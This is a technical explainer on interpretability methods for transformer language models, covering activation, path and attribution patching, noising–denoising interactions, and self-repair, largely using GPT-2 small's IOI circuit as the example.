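recovery = [m(corrupted; c ← clean value) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect on the result, and a score of 1 means it restored the clean result. Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. A patch that raises the corrupted run's logit difference to 0 closes 4 points of the 8-point gap, so it scores 0.5. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and they become unstable when the clean and corrupted runs give nearly the same result.

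A high score can mislead in at least two ways. First, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a corrupted run often strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that simply breaks the model will raise the logit difference towards zero. In the example above, a patch that destroyed the model's preference between the names would score 0.5 without restoring anything. Checking the two logits separately exposes this. Second, the score's denominator can be too large. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) explain in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* that a confident model can have a very large loss when the experimenter grades its answer to the corrupted prompt against the clean answer. Even a poor explanation then seems to recover nearly all of the gap. They suggest comparing with the loss from a uniform guess instead.

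The choice of metric affects the result. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components add to the residual stream, so their contributions to the logits roughly add up too. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit may raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is cruder still, since all the credit goes to whichever component pushes the answer over the threshold.

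In a third variant, the experimenter uses random noise instead of a second prompt, adding it to the token vectors at the start of the model and then restoring clean activations one at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers now use this variant less, partly because the result depends heavily on the noise level. With slightly too little noise, the model still gives the right answer, so there is nothing to restore.

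### Path patching

An ordinary patch changes everything downstream of the component. If patching an S-inhibition head lowers the logit difference, the change may have passed through the name movers, through some other head, or straight to the output. Path patching restricts the routes that a change may take. Wang and colleagues used it to trace the IOI circuit, in four steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and save the activations from both.
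2. Run the original prompt again. Give the sending head its value from the altered prompt, and freeze every other head at its original value. The MLPs recompute.
3. Save the input that now reaches the receiver, for example the queries of the name movers.
4. Run the original prompt a final time with only that input changed, let everything after the receiver recompute, and measure the logit difference.

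Freezing the other heads blocks every path through them. Wang and colleagues measured a head's direct effect on the output by using the final residual stream as the receiver. They recomputed the MLPs' outputs, so a "direct" path in these experiments may still run through an MLP.

Path patching can distinguish two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In the first, head A affects the output only through head B. In the second, A writes to the output directly, and B reads A's signal and boosts or dampens it. Heimersheim and Nanda note that only the second has a direct path from A to the output, so patching that path tells them apart.

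Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two stages, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream. Written out in full, the output is

y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. An experimenter can keep the original prompt in the paths hypothesized to be important and put the altered prompt into the rest. If the hypothesis is right, the output should barely change. The number of paths doubles with every added stage, so in practice researchers treat many of them as a group.

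Researchers tested this on a two-layer attention-only model to study how two induction heads continue a phrase that has appeared before. The few specific paths in the textbook explanation accounted for only 28.2% of the two heads' effect on the loss. Visual inspection suggested that some first-layer heads were also passing on information about the token at their own position, and adding those paths raised the figure to 48.6%. An explanation that seems complete may therefore leave out more than half of what the heads contribute.

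### Attribution patching, a cheaper estimate

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt. That is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small but expensive for the tens of thousands of neurons in a single layer of a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts and then makes one backward pass, the procedure that training uses to work out how sensitive the output is to each internal value. The estimate for a component is

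estimated effect = g · δ

where δ is the difference between the component's activations on the two prompts and g is the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes as the activation starts to move.

Attribution patching estimates a patch's effect by extending a straight line from the unpatched activation, so it fails where the true response curves. If an attention head gives nearly all its attention to one token, a tiny change to its query will barely shift the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero. Replacing the whole query might move the attention to another token and change the answer, but attribution patching would miss this effect.

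In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error to the term ½ δᵀHδ, where H, the matrix of second derivatives, measures the response's curvature. This curvature comes mainly from the layers after the component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the component's own curvature alone gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

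A second backward pass computes the missing term. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the patch into several smaller steps and correct each one. For the five heads or neurons with the largest true effects, they measured error as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
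| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction worked well on IOI in two of these models but did little for factual completion. On Pythia-410M, the change in activation was so large that a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. Errors of this size can alter a proposed circuit. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small is part of the IOI circuit and ranks 7th by exact patching. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, and the one-step correction moved it up to 12th.

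Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt, the estimates for many components err in the same direction. They therefore patch a small sample of components exactly, chosen to include both small and large estimates, and shift all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. They use the rest of the budget to measure exactly the components with the largest estimates.

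With 256 exact measurements per layer on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% on IOI, 20% on subject–verb agreement and 26% on factual completion, compared with a method that uses the same running time entirely to check the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, the reductions were between 14% and 18%. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues used the errors of the largest estimates to shift the others, the average error rose in eight of nine settings.

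They also tested whether the typical error in a head's estimated effect carries over from one set of prompts to another. On factual completion in two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, corrections learned from earlier prompts made estimates of average effects 75% to 79% more accurate than uncorrected attribution patching. On IOI in one of those models, the same procedure increased the error by 52%, probably because of how it selected the heads to measure. They project that, where the method helps, it saves more computation than it uses only after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

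All these corrections are designed to reproduce the result of exact patching. They don't help when that result is misleading, for instance because the patch activates a hidden pathway.

Researchers can use even less compute by skipping intervention and calculating how much each component adds directly to the final score. Nadaf compared these contributions with patching effects in two reward models and found average rank correlations of −0.256 and −0.027. In those models, a component's direct contribution was essentially useless for predicting what would happen if someone changed it.

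### What a result shows about one component

If noising a component damages the behaviour, that component's normal activation was necessary for the behaviour on those prompts. If denoising a component restores the behaviour, its clean activation was sufficient on its own. Neither result shows what the component computes.

A successful denoising experiment is especially easy to overinterpret. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean activation brings back the answer, because that activation already includes the head's contribution. Restoring the head alone does not, since "Peace" is still missing. So denoising can identify a component that carries all the needed information while missing other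 components that the model needs to produce it.

A null result is weaker evidence. The component may play no role, but there are several other possibilities:

- It may carry information that both prompts share. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will miss any part whose job is to register that the answer should be a country.
- It may be necessary without being sufficient, in which case denoising it alone restores nothing.
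- Another component may have compensated for its loss.
- The metric may not register its effect, as when a head raises the logits of both names equally.

A reader can judge between these explanations only if the experimenter reports enough detail. For a single component, that means:

- the prompts, including exactly what differs between the clean and corrupted versions;
- the component and the token positions at which the experimenter replaced its activation;
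- the replacement value and the direction of the patch;
- which later parts recomputed and which stayed frozen;
- the metric, with its values on the unpatched clean and corrupted runs as well as any normalised score;
- the spread across prompts, since an average can conceal effects that cancel out;
- how far the altered activations lie from natural ones;
- whether the figure is an exact measurement or a gradient estimate, and if it is an estimate, how many components the experimenter checked exactly.

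## Why a component's measured effect depends on the others

### Two gates that give opposite results

Suppose two components, A and B, feed into a third, C, and only C directly affects the output. A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted prompt. C could be an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, or an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both are. Heimersheim and Nanda use these two circuits to show that noising and denoising can give different results for the same component.

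To noise A, an experimenter runs the clean prompt with A set to 0 and B left at 1. The OR gate still outputs 1, so the measured effect is 1 − 1 = 0. To denoise A, the experimenter runs the corrupted prompt with A set to 1. The OR gate now outputs 1 instead of 0, so the effect is 1 − 0 = 1. For the AND gate, noising A has an effect of 1 and denoising it has an effect of 0. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third case, a gate that sums its inputs.

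| Run | A | B | OR | AND | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean, with A noised | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted, with A denoised | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noising effect of A | | | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Denoising effect of A | | | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction (noising minus denoising) | | | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The last row shows the interaction effect, the part of A's measured effect that depends on B. With the OR gate, A makes a difference only while B is off, so switching B on lowers A's effect by 1. With the AND gate, A makes a difference only while B is on, so the interaction is +1. With the sum, A has the same effect in both experiments, so the interaction is 0.

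The 2021 version of Craver's test requires both an inhibition result and a stimulation result. Noising is one way to inhibit a component, and denoising is one way to stimulate it. A therefore fails the inhibition condition in the OR circuit and the stimulation condition in the AND circuit, although it belongs to the mechanism in both. An experimenter who knew about B could make A pass by switching B off before inhibiting A in the OR circuit, or by switching B on before stimulating A in the AND circuit. But the four conditions don't identify B as the part to adjust.

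In a transformer, a late head that depends on an earlier one behaves roughly like the AND case, and parallel heads that do the same job behave roughly like the OR case. Chen and colleagues sorted the connections in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit by searching for the circuit once by noising and once by denoising. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and additive if both did. Then they removed one or two connections into the same receiving component. Removing a second AND connection added little damage, removing a single OR connection did little damage, and removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one.

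The OR result is close to guaranteed, because the noising search had already rejected those connections for having little effect on their own. The heads' functions are more informative. The OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function, while the AND gates usually combined heads with different functions. The labels also depend on where each search stops. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some additive connections get the AND label, so Chen and colleagues kept the two circuits about the same size.

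### Noising effect, denoising effect and interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues extend this reasoning from gates to components with any range of values. With m again standing for the metric and c for the component, four runs give the interaction:

interaction = m(clean) − m(clean; c ← corrupted value) − m(corrupted; c ← clean value) + m(corrupted)

The first two terms are the noising effect and the last two subtract the denoising effect, so the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the interaction.

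The names for these quantities come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect. The second is "pure" because it is the effect that passes through the component while every route around it stays at its corrupted value. However, Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect in 2001, used that name for what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect.

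Interactions are common in epidemiology. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a Finnish study of the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, in which drinking alcohol was associated with more infection among younger people and less among older people. A single figure for "the effect of alcohol" would be misleading because the sign of the effect depends on age. Similarly, a head's noising effect measures what the head contributes while the rest of the network processes the clean prompt.

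The interaction also explains why normalised scores for different components need not add up to 1. In the OR circuit, denoising either A or B alone closes the whole gap between the corrupted and clean runs, so their recovery scores add up to 2. In the AND circuit, denoising either one alone closes none of the gap, so the scores add up to 0.

### The route around every component

Interactions between components are hard to avoid in a transformer because the residual stream carries the outputs of earlier layers, and of other heads in the same layer, around every head. Patching a head changes its own contribution but not these other outputs, and later layers receive the sum of them all.

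The head's contribution can depend on what the bypass carries because the later layers rescale the stream, pass it through the nonlinear functions in the MLPs, and turn attention scores into weights with a softmax. If they only took weighted sums of what they read, the contribution would be the same whatever the bypass carried. Suppose, for example, that the later layers squared their input, so that a head's output h and a bypass value r produced (h + r)² = h² + 2hr + r². The middle term depends on both h and r. If switching from the corrupted prompt to the clean one changes h by 1 and r by 3, the interaction is 2 × 1 × 3 = 6.

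The general formula has the same form:

interaction = δ_cᵀ H̄ δ_b

Here δ_c is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_b is the change in the bypass, and H̄ is the curvature of the later layers' response, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction disappears if the component's output is the same on both prompts, if the bypass is the same on both, or if the effects of the two changes on the metric are additive. It can grow when the prompts are further apart or the response is more curved.

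The interaction term resembles the main error in attribution patching, ½ δᵀHδ, but it multiplies the component's change by the bypass's, while that error involves only the component's own change. Correcting that error therefore leaves the interaction in the estimate.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how distance affects the interaction for six IOI heads in GPT-2 small by gradually moving each head's activation towards its corrupted value. The size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. Its sign depended on the head; it was negative for name mover 9.9 and positive for S-inhibition head 8.6.

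### How far the two rankings disagree

The interaction would matter little in practice if noising and denoising ranked components in the same order. To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used exact patching to measure both effects for every attention head in several models, averaged the effects over prompts, and compared the two rankings. One task, Greater-Than, uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32.

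| Task | What changes in the corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swap | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | The first year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | New names, with no repeats | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | New names, with no repeats | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
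| Greater-Than | The first year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small are the most useful comparison because only the corrupted prompts differ, while the model and task are the same. The two rankings are nearly identical when the names are swapped, but the correlation is almost halved when they are replaced with three different names. The correlation for a gender-bias task fell between these, at 0.603. Jesse Vig and colleagues had earlier found nearly equal effects for attention heads on sentences that differed in a single pronoun, and had assumed no interaction. That assumption was reasonable for such similar sentences but does not generalize to other prompts.

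The lowest correlations may exaggerate the problem. Most heads have little effect on any one task, so their order is partly arbitrary, yet they count as much in the correlation as the important heads. But the rankings also differ for heads that plainly matter, including the name movers.

### Benchmarks built from compiled programs

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers whose circuits they already know. The compiler Tracr produces such transformers by converting human-written programs into weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction in all 129 Tracr programs in the repository of InterpBench, a benchmark for interpretability methods. In 99 programs, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

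This is because the Tracr compiler gives each program variable its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only when an operation combines the patched component's output with another value that the corruption changed, for example when it compares two counts. Trained networks don't have this separation.

A method that ranks components by their noising effects can therefore score well on these programs, because they lack the problem that led to correlations of 0.15 and 0.10 in GPT-2. Compiled programs are a poor test of whether a method can handle redundancy or components that depend on each other, but they can still expose other faults, such as missing a component that has a large effect of its own.

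### What the sign of the interaction shows about a head

Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the IOI circuit on 1,000 prompt pairs. The corrupted prompts replaced only the names, using three new ones, so the example about Mary and John might become "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The metric was still the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
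|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | +0.113 | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

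All three name movers have negative interactions. Copying head 9.9's clean output into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, because it adds a preference for "Mary" that nothing else in that run supplies. Removing the same output from a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because the rest of the model also runs on the clean prompt. Head 9.9 ranks first of the 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising. Head 9.6 ranks second by denoising and 142nd by noising, and its noising effect is negative, so an experimenter who used only noising would conclude that the head hurts performance.

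The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Their denoising effects are close to zero, and almost all of their noising effect consists of interaction. On the corrupted prompt, restoring an S-inhibition head can only redirect the name movers among Alice, Bob and Charlie, and none of those names affects the preference for "Mary" over "John". In a clean run, the head's signal determines which name the model copies, so removing it has a large effect. Head 3.0 would thus fail the 2021 stimulation condition on these prompts, even though removing it reduces the preference for "Mary" by 0.544.

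The negative name movers also have positive interactions, but for a different reason. They lower the logit of "Mary" in both kinds of run, but by less in the clean one. A positive interaction can therefore come from a head that supports the answer only in the right context, or from a head that lowers the answer's logit but is partly offset by other heads. Telling these cases apart also requires the denoising effect.

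These averages are precise because they cover so many prompts, but the effects vary widely from prompt to prompt. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than the average effect.

### Effects of several components together

Researchers usually measure components one at a time and then draw conclusions about a group. If E(A) and E(B) are the noising effects of two heads, the effect of noising both is

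E(A and B) = E(A) + E(B) + x(A, B)

where x is the cross-interaction between them. It equals the change in either head's effect once the other is already gone. Its sign runs opposite to that of the interaction in the table of gates. In the OR circuit each input has an effect of 0 and both together have an effect of 1, so x is +1. In the AND circuit each has an effect of 1 and both together still have an effect of 1, so x is −1. The signs differ because the cross-interaction compares a head's effect before and after the other head is corrupted, while the interaction compares its effect in a corrupted run with its effect in a clean one.

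Three components have three pairwise interaction terms and one three-way term. A set of n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 interaction terms, or about 67 million for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. Measurements of single heads don't reveal any of these terms.

Interaction terms can be large. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised all 26 heads of the circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they noised all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68, and the drop was smaller on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other 118 heads account for the difference. Noising them while the circuit is intact lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they normally help. Once the circuit has been noised, noising them as well raises the logit difference by about 1.1, so in that state they push the model towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52, which is larger in magnitude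 than the effect of the outside heads on their own.

Single-component scores can also underestimate the effect of ablating a group. In the Greater-Than task, ablating GPT-2 small's second MLP lowers the metric by 0.374, and ablating its third lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of 0.891. An earlier description of this circuit presented the early MLPs largely as a chain in which each relies on the ones before it. A chain should produce negative cross-interactions, meaning joint effects smaller than the sum, because removing an early MLP already weakens the later ones. Most pairs fit that description, but the third MLP's cross-interactions with the second and the fourth are positive, which suggests that it partly duplicates their function.

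Other studies report similar gaps. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ablating eleven primary and backup name movers together does 1.30 of damage, against 0.67 for the sum of their single effects, while a random set of the same size is close to additive. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies sycophancy (the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear). It reports that ablating ten top-ranked heads together does 0.963 times the sum of their individual damage for one kind of sycophancy and 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum for two others. How close a group is to additive can therefore differ even between related behaviours.

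Measuring pairs of heads also reveals differences that a head's interaction with the whole model doesn't show. The duplicate token heads and the negative name movers all have positive interactions with the whole model, but their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. All 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head have negative cross-interactions, as one would expect if the S-inhibition heads use the signals that the others send. All eight pairings of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover have positive cross-interactions. For example, noising S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm that negative name mover 10.7 does, from 1.25 to 0.62.

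A negative interaction is just as ambiguous. Head 10.10's effect barely changes after all three name movers are removed, even though its interaction of −0.368 might suggest that it duplicates them. Head 10.2, whose interaction is only −0.07, behaves as a dormant backup, with its effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31.

Even a search through every component and every pair may find no sign of a mechanism. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) analyses a circuit with three inputs whose output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If all three inputs start out random, restoring any one or two of them leaves the output at chance, because it still depends on the rest. The output is reliably correct only when all three are restored.

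Ten IOI heads were also tested in all 1,024 combinations of intact and mean-ablated. Restoring name mover 10.0 lowered the logit difference by 0.235 when the other nine heads were ablated, but raised it by about 0.78 in the most favourable combination. For head 9.6, the effect ranged from −1.21 to +0.19. These extremes are taken over 512 settings of the other nine heads, so noise probably widens the ranges somewhat. Pairs of name movers reinforced each other in some settings and substituted for each other in others, which an averaged score for the pair would hide.

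Pairwise measurements are still useful. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) trained a model to predict the results of untested interventions on a synthetic network with a known structure. Increasing the number of pairwise interventions in the training data from 4 to 56 cut the average prediction error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The pairs reliably revealed redundant components but not components that work only in combination. Zhang and colleagues, whose method makes single-component estimates more accurate, likewise warn that accurate single effects do not guarantee a faithful circuit when many components are patched at once.

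### Whether to remove the interaction

If we treat the interaction as contamination, we can exclude it by ranking components by their denoising effect, but in the IOI circuit this would lose most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Noising places all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, while denoising keeps only head 5.5 there, in 19th place. Denoising would restore head 9.9 to first place and move up the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, which noising ranks between 15th and 128th. A circuit built from the denoising ranking would therefore include the heads that copy the name but omit most of the components that select it.

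Another response is to use corrupted prompts that barely differ from the clean ones. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such narrow changes for exploratory work, partly because they make denoising more sensitive and noising less so. Narrow changes do shrink the interaction, but in the IOI task, swapping the two names also pushes all four induction heads out of the top 26 by noising. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt has no repeated name. The noising and denoising rankings agree because those heads now show up in neither.

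Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that researchers should report the interaction, as epidemiologists do, and use it to see when a result depends on context. The case for this is strong because a component's effect depends on what the others are doing, however the components are ranked. The computation required is also modest for single components. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, noising needs 146 runs per prompt pair, including the two unpatched runs, and adding denoising raises the total to 290.

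Interpreting the result is harder. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could match signs to roles because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the roles by hand, partly by ablating groups of heads, and because the IOI circuit divides fairly cleanly into groups with one job each. In a network where many heads share several jobs, one head's interaction would combine its dependence on some heads with its overlap with others. These two effects could cancel, so an interaction near zero would not show that the head acts independently.

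## Redundant components and self-repair

Craver and colleagues use the kidneys to show that an inhibition experiment can miss a component of a mechanism. Either kidney can keep the concentration of the blood within its normal range. If a surgeon removes either one, the other takes on the extra work, and a later blood test will show no change unless the body is under heavy strain. Yet both kidneys normally work, and both are plainly part of the mechanism.

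Craver and colleagues mention one way to count both kidneys as components, which Couch and Harbecke adapted from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. On this view, a part is a component if it is a necessary member of some collection that is sufficient for the phenomenon, even if other collections would also be sufficient. The left kidney and its blood supply are together enough to regulate the blood, but the blood supply alone is not, so the left kidney is a component. The right kidney qualifies in the same way. Craver and colleagues find the idea appealing but say it still needs to be adapted to their own account, which deals with particular events.

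### Active duplicates and dormant backups

Philosophers who study actual causation, or which events caused a particular outcome, distinguish two kinds of redundancy. In overdetermination, two causes are both active and either would have been enough. The kidneys are one example, and another is two shooters who fire at once when either bullet would have killed the victim. In preemption, one shooter fires and kills the victim while a second stands by, ready to fire only if the first does not. In both shootings, the victim would have died even if the first shooter had not fired, so comparing the outcomes with and without that shot shows no effect.

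Joseph Halpern's *Actual Causality* (2016) handles preemption by holding other events fixed as they actually happened. In the preemption case, the second shooter did not fire. If we hold that fixed and remove the first shot, the victim lives, so the first shot caused the death. In the overdetermined case, the second shooter did fire, so the victim dies even without the first shot. Under Halpern's definition, the two shots together are then the cause, and each shot is part of it.

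### A worked example

A network can contain both kinds of redundancy. The OR gate with two active inputs is overdetermined, and denoising finds both inputs even though noising finds neither. A dormant backup is harder to find. Suppose a signal s drives a primary component p, and a backup b responds to the signal only when p is missing:

p = s, b = s(1 − p), y = p + b

The signal is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. "Removing" a component means setting it to 0.

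| Run | s | p | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove p | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with p denoised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted, with b denoised | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove p, hold b at its clean value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either component alone leaves y at 1, so ablation finds neither. Denoising finds p, because copying in its clean value of 1 restores the output. It misses b, whose clean and corrupted values are both 0. The interaction effect for b is also 0, so b appears to do nothing on all three measures.

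The last run applies Halpern's method. With b held at 0, removing p lowers y from 1 to 0, so p's direct contribution is 1. Removing both p and b gives the same result only because b contributes nothing in the clean run. If a backup normally contributed 0.3, holding it at its clean value would preserve that contribution, but removing it would not.

A backup can also go undetected while it is fully active. *Conditional Co-Ablation* constructs a backup that outputs 1 on every run, but this output has no effect on the rest of the network as long as the primary is present. In the intact model, the backup has the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no score based only on those three measurements can distinguish them.

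### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found redundancy while checking that they had identified every name mover. Disabling all three barely hurt the model's performance, so they repeated path patching on the altered model to see which heads now influenced the output. They labelled the eight strongest as backup name movers.

In the intact model, only four of these eight backup heads closely resemble the name movers they replace. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly attends to the first mention of the subject and copies it, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

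In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. This is not directly comparable with the 5% drop that Wang and colleagues reported, because their starting value was higher, at 3.56. Removing the backups along with the name movers lowered the logit difference by nearly twice the sum of their individual effects.

As a group, the backups already contributed 0.57 directly to the logit difference in the intact model, and this contribution about tripled, to 1.68, after the name movers were removed. Holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model prevented this rise and lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

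### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a larger model and on a different task. They used a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of a whole attention or MLP layer with its output on other prompts, then recorded the logit of the token that the intact model had ranked first.

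"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) compares two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when the layer is ablated and later layers recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers that rely on the missing output.

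Later layers partly compensated for the ablation. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 increased the contribution of the attention in layer 20, while the contributions of the other attention layers barely changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also compensated by lowering it less once the attention layer that promoted the token was ablated.

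In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. When the ablated layer was early, later attention layers did more of the compensating, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of the response came from the MLPs.

Either response can make an important part look unimportant. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a part x that adds directly to the output. If a later part always subtracts x, the output is zero with or without x. If a later part supplies a substitute only when x is missing, the output stays at its full value. An experimenter who measured only the total effect of removing x would get zero in both cases.

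### Single heads on ordinary text

Both of these studies used narrow tasks, and each removed several heads at once. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one attention head at a time on general text. For Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, they used a million tokens from its own training data, and they repeated the test on other model families. Their measure was

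self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, because most heads matter on only a few tokens.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied a great deal from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens, later components restored almost none of the removed head's effect. On others they overcorrected, so the model did better without the head. A single repair rate for all late heads, such as 70%, therefore does not fit these results.

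When repair is only partial, researchers can usually still tell which heads matter most. A few heads usually have far larger effects than the rest, so they stand out even after repair hides part of their effect. Heads near the cut-off are easier to misclassify. A researcher may include one and leave out another only because the model compensated more for the loss of the second.

### How the damage is offset

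Four explanations are on offer for how a network recovers within a single forward pass. They can all operate at once.

**Layer normalisation.** Before the model converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that points in the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If S is the original factor and S′ the factor after the ablation, and the head acts only on the final stream, then

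change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, even though no other component has responded to the loss of the head.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They treat this as a rough indication because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average. Other studies find less. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, report that normalisation accounts for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* froze the normalisation factors, the IOI backups kept about 80% of the growth in their ablation effects.

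The choice of metric may explain some of this gap. Rushing and Nanda measured the logit of one token, while Ahmad and colleagues measured the difference in logits between two sets of answers. If normalisation rescales by 1.02, it adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but only 0.08 to a logit difference of 4. If the head had contributed 0.5 to that difference, normalisation would restore very little of the loss.

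**Erasure by MLPs.** Some neurons in late MLPs partly cancel the output of earlier components. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

Rushing and Nanda traced much of the MLP response to a small number of neurons. When they studied one late head in Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that contributed most to the repair made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the neurons involved change with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also shifted slightly in both directions. Rushing and Nanda give no overall figure for the share of self-repair that erasure explains.

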